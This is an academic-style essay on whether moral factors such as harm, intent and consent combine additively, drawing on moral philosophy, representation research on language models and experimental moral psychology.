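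As before, a factor scores 1 if present and −1 if absent. If each factor has a weight of 1, the totals are as follows.

| Factors present | Total | Right if the total must exceed 0 | Right if the total must be at least 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | yes | yes |
| One only | 0 | no | yes |
| Neither | −2 | no | no |

The strict cut-off produces the conjunctive pattern and the lenient one produces the disjunctive pattern. Changing the weights cannot reverse this. A disjunctive case with the strict cut-off needs w₁ − w₂ > 0 and −w₁ + w₂ > 0, and adding these gives 0 > 0. A conjunctive case with the lenient cut-off needs both expressions to be below zero, and adding them gives 0 < 0. A theory with one cut-off for all acts therefore cannot produce both patterns.

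Keeling thinks either choice creates a problem. Someone who denies that disjunctive cases exist must hold that two reasons, each sufficient alone, never occur together. The obvious way to guarantee this is for one reason to disable the other, but then reasons are no longer independent. Someone who denies that conjunctive cases exist has almost no need for addition, since the simpler rule of acting if there is a sufficient reason to would cover the remaining cases.

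The additivist's natural response is to let the cut-off vary. Keeling replies that something besides the weights would then help determine what is right, and the additivist would have to say what it is. It can't be a priority ranking of the factors, because two cases with identical factors can need different cut-offs. If a court asks a witness to affirm that she saw both of two defendants enter the bank, she must have seen both, but if it asks her to affirm that she saw at least one of them, one is enough. Keeling also tries scoring an absent factor as 0 instead of −1, but this works only for disjunctive cases.

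The dilemma is less serious for a trained model, whose cut-off is adjustable. A language model reads the court's question along with the facts, so it can apply a different standard to each question, but it still has to learn which standard applies. If every training case contains both factors or neither, the cases fit the two patterns equally well.

### Consent as a gating factor

Consent is the clearest everyday case of one moral factor controlling the effect of another. In *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996), the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd treats it as a power to change other people's rights and duties by an act of will. In her examples, consent "turns a trespass into a dinner party", a battery into a handshake and a theft into a gift. These acts are harmless once people have agreed to them. Hurd's review of Peter Westen's book *The Logic of Consent* adds the more difficult example of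 football, in which players agree to contact that does hurt them.

Take a scale on which 0 is neutral and negative numbers are worse. Suppose that harm without consent scores −6, consent without harm scores 0, and a case with neither scores 0. The additive prediction for consented harm is then:

−6 + 0 − 0 = −6

If people judge a painful but fair tackle to be near 0, the interaction is 0 − (−6) = 6, as large as the effect of harm. Giving consent a weight of 6 would correct this score, but every consented act that harms nobody, including a handshake, would then score +6 under an additive rule. If harm really has no effect when the victim has consented, no strictly increasing change of scale can remove the interaction either.

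Consent may not remove all of an act's wrongness, however. Hurd distinguishes cases where consent makes a wrong act right from cases where it gives only a "stained permission", meaning that the act remains wrong in some sense but nobody has a right that the agent refrain from it. Her example is a woman who relies on repeated abortions instead of contraception. Hurd argues that even a committed supporter of abortion rights could criticise this choice while accepting that the doctor acts permissibly. An experimenter who asks how wrong such an act is may therefore get a different pattern from one who asks whether it is permissible, because consent could remove the whole effect of a factor on permissibility but only part of its effect on wrongness.

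Other factors can also switch consent off. Hurd argues that the conditions that defeat consent are the same as those that excuse a wrongdoer from blame, such as youth, insanity, involuntary intoxication and duress. This creates an interaction among three factors. Suppose that someone spiked Ana's drink before she agreed to spar, and that her intoxication affects the score only by invalidating her consent. Harm alone scores −6, harm with intoxication scores −6, harm with valid consent scores 0, and every case without harm scores 0. The formula for a rule that allows interactions between pairs of factors, but not among all three, predicts this for the full combination:

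0 + (−6) + 0 − (−6) − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0

The correct score is −6, because Ana's agreement doesn't count. A learner can know how every pair of these factors interacts and still wrongly judge the blow innocent.

### Weights that depend on context

Kagan's cases show at most that additivity and atomism can't both be true. In *A Holist Balance Scale*, Tucker (2022) keeps additivity and gives up atomism. He distinguishes a reason's default weight, which it has apart from any context, from its embedded weight, which it has in a particular case. A disabler takes away a reason's weight, and an enabler gives weight to a fact that has none by default. Amplifiers strengthen a reason, and attenuators weaken it. The context fixes the embedded weights before they are added.

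In these terms, harm has a default weight of −6, and consent is a disabler that reduces its embedded weight to 0. Ana's spiked drink disables consent in turn. Tucker's framework allows for such higher-order conditions, and also for changes of degree. In one of his examples, a benefit to Bert or to Ernie has a weight of 10 when only that person can benefit, but when both can, the total is 18, not 20. The weights add up to 18 if each benefit attenuates the other, so that each has an embedded weight of 9.

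Tucker thinks the best argument for context-sensitive weights comes from partiality. A man can save either his wife or two strangers, and it seems permissible for him to save his wife. The marriage may give him an additional, very weighty reason, or it may amplify the reason he has to save anyone, so that his wife's life weighs more for him than a stranger's. A new factor and a change in the weight of an old one could therefore produce the same verdict, which makes it hard to infer a model's factors from its verdicts.

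The philosopher Dalia Drai objects that a theory like Tucker's has no principled way to assign default weights. Tucker answers that we can work backwards from which acts are permissible to what the default weights must be, which he regards as ordinary scientific method. This is a reasonable way to organise verdicts we already have, but a held-out combination has no verdict to work back from, so the learner needs rules about disablers and attenuators that carry over from other cases.

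The more general such a rule is, the less has to be learned case by case. Ten kinds of harm, each with and without consent, make 20 cases. If consent disables every kind of harm completely, ten weights and one rule cover all of them. If it disables some harms and only attenuates others, the learner also has to know which harms it disables. Most people would accept that consent removes what is wrong with the pain of a tattoo, but many would deny that it does so for a fatal duel. Tucker can therefore keep addition as the last step in reaching a verdict, but the difficult part of judging a new combination is working out the weights before they are added.

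### Whose consent, and to what

The calculations above treat consent as either present or absent, but a person consents to a particular act by a particular person. Hurd describes consent as a mental state with a specific content. Roughly, the person who consents must intend the things that would make the other person's act an offence without consent. In a note, Hurd discusses a woman who has sex with a man because she mistakenly believes that he is the actor Robert Redford. On Hurd's account, she has not consented to sex with this man. He may still not be liable for rape, since he could reasonably have believed that she was consenting, but that concerns his state of mind, not hers.

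A model therefore needs role binding, which means keeping track of which person or act a factor belongs to. Suppose that a patient agrees to an operation on her left or right knee, and a surgeon operates on the left or right knee. The operation is acceptable only if the two match. Let f be any score for the operation she agreed to, and g any score for the operation performed. Write L for left and R for right. The totals for the two matching pairs and the two mismatched pairs are:

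Matching: [f(L) + g(L)] + [f(R) + g(R)]

Mismatched: [f(L) + g(R)] + [f(R) + g(L)]

Both lines contain the same four terms, so the totals are equal. If both matching pairs scored higher than both mismatched pairs, the first total would be greater. So no sum f + g can put the two acceptable operations above the two unacceptable ones.

The proof holds however complicated f and g are, and it still holds if the sum is rescaled by a strictly increasing function, because the rescaling preserves the order of the scores. The proof also applies to people. Suppose either Ana or Ben has agreed to be hit, and either Ana or Ben gets hit. No sum of a score for who agreed and a score for who got hit can separate the two cases where the person hit is the one who agreed from the two cases where it is the other person. The algebra resembles Keeling's proof that no weights can represent a verdict that depends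 on whether two factors have the same value. Neither Keeling nor Hurd applies the algebra to consent, so the moral application here extends their work and rests on the algebra alone.

Matching is therefore harder for an additive rule than simple gating is. With simple gating, the rule can still give the right yes-or-no answers if its cut-off is adjusted, but no cut-off gives the right answers in the knee example.

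### Rules and representations with structure

The legal scholar John Mikhail's theory of moral grammar describes how people could combine moral factors without adding them up. He proposes that people judge a new act by first working out its structure, much as a speaker can understand a new sentence by recognising its grammatical structure. They identify the order of events, what caused what, which effects were good or bad, and which effects the agent intended as an end or a means rather than merely foresaw. They then apply rules to this structured description, including prohibitions on battery and homicide that resemble those in law.

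In Mikhail's account, one of the rules prohibits battery, which is roughly purposely or knowingly making harmful or offensive contact with someone without that person's consent. This definition contains an interaction, since harmful contact counts as battery only if consent is absent. It also binds roles, because the consent must come from the person who suffers the contact. Someone who knows the rule can work out that it doesn't prohibit a deliberate bruise in an agreed sparring match, even without having seen such a case. A left-knee operation on a patient who agreed only to a right-knee operation does break the rule, provided that consent under the rule covers only the operation she agreed to. To judge new cases correctly in this way, the learner must have the correct rule and identify the parts of the act correctly.

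A language model would need some way to carry this structure in vectors. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, study one proposal, the tensor product representation. It divides a structure into roles, such as "first position" or "subject", and fillers, such as a number or a word. Each filler has a vector f and each role has a vector r. The model binds them by multiplying every entry of f by every entry of r, written f ⊗ r, and then adds up the results:

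h = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ

The knees make a small example. Let the fillers be left knee = (1, 0) and right knee = (0, 1), and let the roles be agreed to = (1, 0) and performed = (0, 1). If the patient agreed to an operation on the left knee and the surgeon operated on the right, the representation is this grid:

| | Agreed to | Performed |
|---|---|---|
| Left knee | 1 | 0 |
| Right knee | 0 | 1 |

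If the patient agreed to the right knee and the surgeon operated on the left, the 1s in the grid move to the other two cells, but a plain sum of the vectors for "left", "right", "agreed to" and "performed" stays the same. Zhang and McCoy make this point with number sequences, where a plain sum of the numbers can't distinguish 2, 1, 7 from 2, 7, 1. Multiplying the grid by a role's vector recovers that role's filler. In the original case, multiplying by the vector for "agreed to" gives (1, 0), or left knee.

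Binding alone doesn't solve the matching problem. The grid is the sum of a part that depends on the operation she agreed to and a part that depends on the operation performed, so any linear readout of it has the form f + g, which the proof rules out. But the grid preserves both fillers, so a later step could recover them, multiply their corresponding entries and add the products, which gives 1 if the knees are the same and 0 if they differ. Attention heads compare vectors by a similar multiplication, so language models have components that could in principle do this.

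Zhang and McCoy tested how well the formula fits real networks. They trained small recurrent networks to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers, and fitted a filler-role approximation to the networks' internal vectors. When they gave the approximate vector to the part of the network that produces the output, the output was correct 99.97% of the time on average. They also tested the approximation on sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. It explained over 90% of the variation in the vectors of three text-embedding models, and over 60% in three language models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B.

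These results make it plausible that a model uses filler-role structure to represent who did what to whom. However, the sentences all had the same simple form, and none included what anyone had agreed to. A model could bind "actor" to the subject of a sentence and still fail to represent which of two operations a patient had accepted. The fit is also looser for the language models, where up to 40% of the variation may have some other source.

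### A separate feature for harm without consent

An additivist can answer the consent example by choosing a different factor, "harm without consent", which equals 1 when someone suffers a harm they haven't agreed to and 0 otherwise. With a weight of −6, this factor alone gives the right score in all four cases, and it can be added to other factors. As with the lie to the gunman, a language model's non-linear layers could compute it.

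The reply is mathematically correct, but it makes the list of factors longer. Ten factors form 45 pairs and 120 triples, while twenty form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Most of these combinations probably don't need their own feature, but the learner has to find out which do. Ana's spiked drink shows that pairs won't always be enough, because "harm without consent" has to become "harm without valid consent".

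The feature must also work in new cases. Suppose a model's training includes blows and thefts, with and without consent, and the model then has to judge the publication of someone's private letters. Separate features for "blow without consent" and "taking without consent" would not apply to the letters. If the model has a single general feature instead, an earlier part of the model must detect that publication requires consent, identify whose consent it requires, and determine whether that person agreed to this particular publication. The interaction then still occurs within the computation of the feature.

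In the knee example, a model could have one feature for "agreed to the left and operated on the left" and another for "agreed to the right and operated on the right". Adding these two features would give a perfect score for matching. With a hundred possible operations, the model would need a hundred such features, and learning the first 99 would not create the last. Zhang and McCoy raise the same objection to treating every pairing of a word and a grammatical position as a separate concept, and add that this hides how the pairings are related. A model with a step that compares any two operations would need only a vector that represents the hundredth operation both as the one agreed to and as the one performed. Both kinds of model could judge the 99 familiar operations perfectly, so only the unfamiliar one would distinguish them.

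## The view that there are no stable factors to combine

### Holism about reasons

The accounts of consent and self-defence so far assume that some rule, however complicated, determines when one factor changes another's effect. Moral particularists doubt this. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, describes the view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Particularism*. The boldest form of the view denies that there are any defensible moral principles. A more cautious form, which Dancy thinks may be the strongest that can be defended, allows that some principles may be true but denies that moral judgment depends on them.

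The main argument for particularism is the holism of reasons. Selim Berker gives an exact version in a seminar handout, *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013). According to holism, any non-moral property that provides a reason for or against an act in one possible circumstance provides a reason on the other side, or no reason at all, in another possible circumstance. Berker collects Dancy's examples. Pleasure usually counts in favour of an act, but the pleasure a boy gets from squashing worms counts against his doing it. If I borrow a book from you, I normally have a reason to return it to you, but not if you stole it from the library.

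Dancy insists that such reasons are not outweighed. When something looks red, that is usually a reason to believe it is red. For someone who knows that a drug has swapped red and blue in their vision, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue. Dancy thinks it would be strange if moral reasons worked differently from all others. Berker is less sure about the drug example, because some philosophers would say that the appearance still supports "red" and that knowledge of the drug outweighs it.

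Holism needs factors that recur. Being funny can count for telling a joke at a party and against telling one at a funeral only if both jokes share that feature. So a holist can accept that a model recognises harm correctly in every cell of a grid, but still deny that recognising the harm settles whether it counts for or against an action.

### Holism with and without rules

Holism alone doesn't rule out moral principles, because a factor could change sides according to a rule we can state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives Kant as a likely example. On this reading, a person's happiness counts in favour of an act if the happiness and the way of getting it are consistent with Kant's supreme moral principle, and otherwise counts for nothing. Tucker's context-sensitive weights allow similar rules. Dancy replies that, if holism is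 true, any principles that happened to hold would be "cosmic accidents". His opponents answer that this depends on what goodness is. If being good is the same thing as being a pleasure without malice, for example, then it is no accident that pleasures without malice are good.

Particularists therefore need something stronger than holism. Berker (2007) identifies two claims they make. The first is that no finite statement captures when a non-moral feature provides a reason, so nobody could list all the circumstances in which Ana's bruise counts against Ben. The second is that no finite statement captures how the reasons in a case combine into a verdict, so a learner who knew which way the bruise, the intent and the agreement each counted would still have no formula for the verdict. Berker argues that anyone who accepts both claims no longer has a coherent idea of a reason, because it becomes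 unclear what "counting in favour" of an act means.

The obvious defence of principles is to describe the reason more fully. My reason for returning the book may be that I borrowed it and it was rightfully yours, not just that I borrowed it from you. Replacing "harm" with "harm without consent" works the same way. Dancy objects that the description will keep growing until it includes nearly everything about the act, and will then be useless for judging anything else. Berker answers that it is hard to think of more than three or four extra conditions for any of Dancy's examples. The number matters to a learner because four yes-or-no conditions can occur in 16 combinations, which experience could plausibly cover, while forty can occur in over a trillion.

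### The argument from learning

The best-known objection to particularism concerns how anyone could learn to make moral judgments if it were true. Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, start from how descriptions guide verdicts. We hear that someone broke a promise and think the act wrong. We change our minds when we learn that breaking it saved a life, then return to our first verdict when we learn that many more people died as a result. Jackson, Pettit and Smith can accept that a factor may count in favor of an act in one case and against it in another, but they object to the idea that no pattern connects descriptions with verdicts.

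People learn the words "right" and "wrong" from a finite number of examples, then apply them to acts they have never come across. They have only a description of each new act to judge it by. If wrong acts had nothing in common that a description could capture, people could not use the old examples to judge new ones. Since people do manage to extend these words, there must be a pattern for them to learn, and a full statement of that pattern would be a moral principle, however long.

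The sparring grid shows why a learner needs a pattern. If every way of marking its eight cells "permissible" or "wrong" is equally likely to begin with, a learner that knows the seven familiar verdicts can predict the eighth no better than chance. Under the same assumption, knowing the verdicts in 1,000 cells of a ten-factor grid would not help it predict the other 24. To beat chance, a learner must favour some patterns over others, and the correct verdicts must tend to fit the patterns it favours.

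Shapelessness is the claim that the acts a moral term applies to share no descriptive pattern. Tsu defends this claim in *Shapelessness and predication* and finds no compelling argument against it in Jackson, Pettit and Smith's work.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dancy describes moral learning by comparing moral concepts with the word "and". "Two and two make four" doesn't mean that two makes four and that two makes four. "John and Mary lifted the boulder" may mean that neither could have done it alone. A competent speaker knows a range of things that "and" can do, with no core meaning behind them, and can cope with new uses. Similarly, someone who understands cruelty knows the kinds of difference it can make and can spot a new one. This describes the ability well but doesn't explain how someone could acquire it from a finite number of examples. Dancy looked to artificial neural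 networks for that explanation.

### Similarity in place of rules

The philosopher Paul Churchland had long argued that neural networks are a better model of moral knowledge than a list of rules, and Andy Clark made a similar case. In *Rules* (2015), Churchland compares a morally experienced person to an athlete, a pianist or a chess master. He argues that no living creature could search a vast stock of rules, find the relevant ones and apply them in time to act. The comparison doesn't prove that there are no rules, because a fluent speaker can hear at once that a sentence is ungrammatical even if the language has a strict grammar.

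Churchland proposes instead that a network learns to arrange cases as points in a space, so that cases calling for the same response lie close together. Clusters form around typical examples, or prototypes, and a new case gets the verdict of the cluster it falls into. This provides the pattern that Jackson, Pettit and Smith ask for, but specifying it may take thousands of numbers, and there may be no short rule that captures it.

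Such a learner can judge the deliberate bruise with consent by finding the most similar familiar case. Three familiar cases differ from it in one factor each. The table repeats their ratings, where 0 is blameless, and gives their distances from the new case on two invented measures. Consent counts as a minor difference on the first measure and a major one on the second.

| Familiar case | Rating | Distance if consent is minor | Distance if consent is major |
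|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate bruise, no consent | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Accidental bruise, consent | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Deliberate blow without a bruise, consent | 0 | 2 | 1 |

On the first measure, the nearest case is the assault, so the learner condemns Ben. On the second, both of the nearest cases are rated 0, so the learner gets the right answer. A learner that remembers all seven familiar cases judges those seven correctly on either measure.

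Judging by similarity to stored cases therefore depends on learning which differences matter, and "consent matters a great deal when someone gets hurt" sounds very like a rule. A defender of principles can say that the stored cases and the distance measure together make up a rule. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, by the philosopher Marcello Guarini, calls a standard "surveyable" if it is short and simple enough for a person to reason with. Thousands of connection strengths in a network are finite, but nobody could use them as a premise in an argument. If the particularist accepts the prototype reply, the two sides agree that there is a pattern and disagree about whether anyone could state it in a usable form.

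### Guarini's experiment

Guarini tested Dancy's suggestion by training small neural networks on simple cases of killing and letting die. Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, reports 22 training cases and 38 further ones. In one training case, Jack kills Jill and innocent lives are saved, which Guarini labelled permissible. In another, he kills her and makes a lot of money, which Guarini labelled impermissible. Most cases also appeared with the names swapped.

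Wallach describes the network as relatively good at sorting the new cases, but it was sensitive to the choice of training cases. If Jack and Jill did not do the same things in the training cases, the network could become biased for or against one sex. The names are morally irrelevant, but they are part of what makes two cases similar.

Guarini (2006), in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, concluded that networks might manage non-trivial classification without moral principles, but that reclassification is more of a problem. People reclassify a case when they change their mind about it after comparing it with another. According to Wallach, Guarini's network could not work out a principle or give a reason for its verdicts, and Guarini regards being able to do so as essential for more sophisticated artificial moral agents.

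Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, examines the internal workings of a later version of the network. This version reads a case one phrase at a time: who acts, whether they kill or allow someone to die, who dies, and then any motives and consequences. Each phrase is a list of eight numbers. The network combines it with a copy of its previous hidden state, which has 24 numbers, so the final hidden state reflects the whole case. The target output is 1 for permissible and −1 for impermissible. Because phrases such as "kills" and "in self-defence" are already encoded as vectors, the experiment tests only the step from factors to verdict, not the recognition of factors in ordinary prose.

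In a companion paper, Guarini trained this version on 59 cases and tested it on 267. He trained it to classify killing someone to escape an imposed burden as impermissible and letting someone die for the same reason as permissible. Each pairing appeared in four training cases and 33 test cases, and the network classified all 66 test cases accordingly. Because both pairings were in the training set, this result does not show that the network could combine factors that had appeared only separately in training.

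Guarini then tested the factors separately. The network classified a bare killing, with no motive or consequence, as impermissible. When he replaced "kills" with a vector the network had never seen but kept the freedom from a burden, the network classified the case as permissible. Killing and revenge generally moved the hidden state one way along its main axis of variation, while self-defence and the relief of suffering moved it the other way. Guarini concluded that each factor pushes in a constant direction, although the strength can vary. This counts against Dancy's hope that networks would do without general standards of any kind. However, Guarini chose the verdicts the network learned from, so its tidy structure may reflect those verdicts, and a network that learned from messier ones might look different.

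Guarini also argues that the most extreme holism makes learning from cases impossible. Suppose a learner has seen factors A and B together, and factors B, C and D together, and now meets A with D. The old cases can help only if the learner can infer from them whether A and D tend to count for or against an action. If factors have no tendencies outside the cases in which they occur, the learner has nothing to apply to the new case and can only recall past verdicts.

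Dancy's own holism is more moderate because it allows factors a default direction, which other features of a case can cancel or reverse. Pain, for example, is bad by default, and we need an explanation only when it isn't bad. A learner with defaults can judge new combinations, but it will misjudge cases whenever it misses an exception, and Dancy doesn't think there is a usable list of exceptions to learn.

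Guarini suspects that real exceptions are rarer than they look. He imagines people trapped in a cave because a large man is stuck in the only exit. Killing him to save everyone seems morally closer to badly wounding him for the same purpose than to asking him to try to climb out. This would be hard to explain if saving lives cancelled the badness of killing. The killing still seems to count against the act, even if the lives saved outweigh it.

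### Predictions for a language model

The prototype version of particularism predicts that a language model will judge familiar cases well and do worse as cases become less familiar. On the additive view, an odd combination should be no harder than a common one, as long as the model recognises every factor. If the model judges by similarity to familiar cases, a consensual bruise in a boxing ring should be easy, because stories about boxing are common, while the same three factors in an unfamiliar ritual should be harder. Some philosophers who think of moral wisdom as a skill accept that it can fail in completely novel circumstances, so a few failures on strange cases would not refute their view.

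When the model is wrong, its verdict should also be the one that was right for the past case most like the new one. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, found errors of roughly this kind in classifiers trained on *Moral Stories*, a dataset of short narratives. He changed a few words in each situation, sometimes only three to five, so that the correct verdict changed but most of the text stayed the same. Accuracy fell from 99.8% to as low as 51%, about chance. A classifier that relied on overall resemblance would make these errors, but so would one that had learned the right moral rule and did not detect the changed words. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to check whether the classifier's hidden states encoded the change.

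The last prediction is that directions for moral factors shift with context. Suppose that adding harm to a story moves the hidden state by (1, 0) in stories about assaults and by (0, 1) in stories about surgery. A probe with direction (1, 0) would then detect harm in the assault stories but miss it in the surgery stories. Holism by itself doesn't require such shifts, since a model could represent harm the same way everywhere and vary only how harm affects the verdict. Shapelessness makes them more likely for factors that are themselves partly moral, such as cruelty, because an insult and a deliberate silence may both be cruel without sharing any simple description.

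Shifting directions or effects would not establish particularism, though, because they are also compatible with the milder view that factors interact by rules that can be stated. A researcher could look for a short rule that describes how consent changes the effect of harm in stories about sparring, tattoos and surgery, then test whether it predicts the change in stories about something else, such as publishing private letters. Accurate predictions would favour the milder view, while particularism would gain support if every such rule failed to predict the change in the next setting even though the model's verdicts there remained good.

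## How people combine moral factors

To test whether a model combines harm, intent and consent correctly, researchers need to know which judgments are correct. The three views disagree about this, and philosophers have no agreed list of verdicts, so researchers usually compare models with people. Psychologists have measured how human ratings change when several moral factors vary together. Only some of the results look additive, and whether they do often depends on the scale.

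### Intention and outcome

The usual experiment crosses what an agent intends with what actually happens. Gan, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *Temporal Dynamics of the Integration of Intention and Outcome*, gave 27 students 40 stories in four versions each. The agent either meant to cause harm or didn't, and harm either followed or didn't. The students rated each action from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (permissible), with these averages:

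| | No harm results | Harm results |
|---|---|---|
| No harm intended | 5.86 | 3.48 |
| Harm intended | 2.32 | 1.29 |

A bad outcome lowers an innocent agent's score by 2.38 points but a malicious agent's by only 1.03. If the effects of intent and outcome were additive, successful harm would score 3.48 + 2.32 − 5.86 = −0.06. It actually scores 1.29, so the interaction is 1.29 − (−0.06) = 1.35. *Neuroanatomical correlates of forgiving unintentional harms* also reports that the outcome matters more when the agent meant no harm.

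But −0.06 isn't on the scale. Attempted harm averages 2.32, so a bad outcome can lower the rating by at most 1.32 points, and the students' averages could not have been additive given the other three cells. A simple rescaling also removes the interaction. If we replace the four averages with their ranks, from 1 for successful harm to 4 for no harm, a bad outcome lowers the rank by one whatever the intention, and a bad intention lowers it by two whatever the outcome. Some order-preserving rescaling will remove the interaction from any two-by-two grid in which each factor always moves the ratings in the same direction. We can keep the two middle ratings fixed and move the highest and lowest until each factor has the same effect at both levels of the other.

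Intention and outcome did not interact when another 28 students rated how much praise people deserved for intended or accidental help. In the pilot ratings for these stories, a good outcome added 1.16 points without a helpful intention and 1.12 with one. Taking logarithms nearly removes the interaction for harm, because a bad outcome divides the rating by about 1.7 in one row and 1.8 in the other. But it would create an interaction for help, because a good outcome multiplies the rating by 1.44 without a helpful intention and 1.21 with one. Permissibility and praise are different questions and may need different scales, but making both additive requires a separate transformation for each.

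The choice of scale can also reveal an interaction. *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026) reanalyzes data from an experiment that had found no interaction between intent and the moral domain of the act. The original analysis treated the steps of the rating scale as equal in size. The interaction is significant in the same data under a model that assumes only that the steps are in order.

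### Who caused the harm

An outcome can be bad without the agent having caused it. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) separated these two factors and also split intention into belief and desire. In one of its stories, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. She may or may not believe that the heat will burn her partner's hand, and she may or may not want it to. The partner either gets burned or lets go in time. Cushman used eight such settings and asked different groups of people different questions. The table gives the percentage of the variation in average ratings within a setting that each factor explained.

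| | Wrongness | Permissibility | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 62 | 63 | 50 | 38 |
| Desire | 21 | 21 | 13 | 30 |
| Outcome | 3 | 3 | 22 | 20 |

The effects were "largely additive", and the few significant interactions each explained less than 1% of the variation. Cushman had not expected this. A long-standing theory of blame holds that people blame an agent only if the agent both caused and intended the harm, which predicts large interactions. The weights depended on the question people were asked. People judging wrongness almost ignored the outcome, while people judging blame or punishment gave it more weight.

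Cushman then changed the harmless version of each story so that the harm still happened, but from another cause. For example, Jenny's partner lets go and then burns her hand on a different piece of metal. The agent's belief now affected blame and punishment more when she had caused the harm than when she hadn't. This interaction explained 5% of the variation in each, and it did not appear for wrongness.

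*The Effects of Intent, Outcome, and Causality on Moral Judgments* (Gaboriaud, Gautheron and colleagues, 2022) tested all three factors in one experiment with 60 everyday stories. Students in France assigned the agent in each story between 0 and 6 penalty tokens.

| | No harm | Harm from another cause | Harm caused by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not intended | 1.47 | 1.97 | 2.77 |
| Intended | 3.19 | 3.50 | 4.56 |

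Causing the harm added 0.80 tokens when the agent meant no harm and 1.06 when the agent meant it, a small but significant interaction. It also disappears with rescaling. Replacing the six averages with their ranks gives 1, 2 and 3 in the top row and 4, 5 and 6 in the bottom row, so intention adds exactly three ranks in every column.

In *Wrongness and Blame Judgments and Their Dynamics*, Gaboriaud, Gautheron and colleagues (2024) later asked 144 students about both wrongness and blame. A harmful outcome added 0.85 points on a seven-point scale when the agent had not intended harm and 0.71 when the agent had. Causing the harm counted for more in blame (0.98) than in wrongness (0.82). The weights of intention and outcome did not differ significantly between the two questions, so the contrast between wrongness and blame was much weaker than the one Cushman found. Even so, human ratings of blame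 may be the wrong standard for checking a model's answers about wrongness.

One of Cushman's findings, if it held up, would be impossible to remove by rescaling. A runner sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's salad in the false belief that the rival is fatally allergic to them. The rival is unharmed in one version and dies in the other because the salad happens to contain hazelnuts, to which he really is allergic. In the first sample, 19.5% of people gave the runner no prison time when the rival lived and 34.5% gave none when he died. In a second sample, the figures were 16% and 45%. Cushman calls this "blame blocking" because people look for the cause of the death and stop once they find that it isn't the runner. A death would then raise the punishment if the runner caused it and lower it if the hazelnuts did, and no order-preserving rescaling can reconcile opposite effects. In the French ratings,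 though, agents who intended harm got slightly more punishment when harm came from another cause (3.50) than when there was none (3.19).

### Personal force

Trolley problems offer a better candidate for an interaction that rescaling can't remove. Most people would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but wouldn't push a man off a footbridge to stop it. The cases differ in at least two ways. The man on the footbridge is a means of stopping the trolley, whereas the death on the side track is a side effect. Pushing also involves personal force. In *Pushing moral buttons*, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) define this as force that the agent's muscles generate and that directly strikes the victim. Personal force doesn't require physical contact. People judged pushing the man with a pole about as harshly as pushing him by hand, but were more lenient if the agent used a switch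 to drop him through a trapdoor.

To separate force from intention, Greene and colleagues gave each of 366 people one of four dilemmas about an agent called Joe, who can save five people:

- Joe diverts the trolley onto a loop, where one person's body stops it (intended harm, no force).
- Joe diverts it onto the same loop, but a heavy weight behind the person stops it (side effect, no force).
- Joe runs along a narrow footbridge to reach a switch and knocks someone off on the way (side effect, force).
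- Joe has to push someone off the footbridge to get to the switch (intended harm, force).

Ratings of the first three did not differ significantly, but participants rated the push lower than each of them. Force and intention therefore seemed to matter only when they occurred together. Calling the harm "intended" is open to question here, as Greene and colleagues admit, because Joe needs the person out of the way but doesn't need him to die.

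They then reanalysed older ratings of 19 other dilemmas, on a scale where 1 means forbidden, 4 permissible and 7 obligatory.

| | No personal force | Personal force |
|---|---|---|
| Harm as a means | 3.58 | 2.92 |
| Harm as a side effect | 4.25 | 4.53 |

The additive prediction for a forceful, intended harm is 3.58 + 4.53 − 4.25 = 3.86, almost a point above the actual rating. This time intention also had an effect without force, though a weaker one than with force. Force lowers the rating of intended harms but raises the rating of unintended ones, so the effects can't be made additive by converting the ratings to ranks or by any other rescaling that preserves their order.

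That conclusion rests on the 0.28-point rise in the bottom row, which was not statistically significant. The interaction can be removed if force actually makes side effects slightly worse, but not if force has no effect on them. Nineteen dilemmas, only three of them with forceful intended harm, are too few to tell which is true. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022), an international replication, found the effect of personal force in every cultural cluster, but the evidence for its interaction with intention was inconclusive in the Eastern and Southern clusters.

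### Millions of choices about a car

Small experiments can look only for interactions that someone has already thought of. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, collected about forty million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, used the 15 million in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. They began with an additive model in which the value of a group is

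v = u₁l₁ + u₂l₂ + … + u₂₀l₂₀ + λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂

There are 20 kinds of character, such as a man, a girl, a female doctor or a dog. The group contains lᵢ characters of kind i, each worth uᵢ. The last two terms are penalties, one that applies if the car must swerve to save the group and one that applies if the group is crossing illegally. The log-odds of saving the group on the left are its value minus the value of the group on the right.

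The additive model has 22 parameters and predicted 75.6% of the decisions in a test set. A neural network with more than 3,000 parameters did worse when both were trained on little data, but it overtook the additive model as the data grew and reached 76.8%. The network's advantage must have come from a pattern the additive model couldn't express.

To find the pattern, Agrawal and colleagues looked for dilemmas where the additive model and the network disagreed most. Comparing the additive model with the raw data would have been misleading, because the largest errors in a huge dataset are often noise. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 participants apparently chose to kill four people to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11 to 26% chose to kill the people, and the network predicted 17% for the first. They call their method scientific regret minimization because it penalises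 a simple model only for errors that a better predictor shows to be avoidable.

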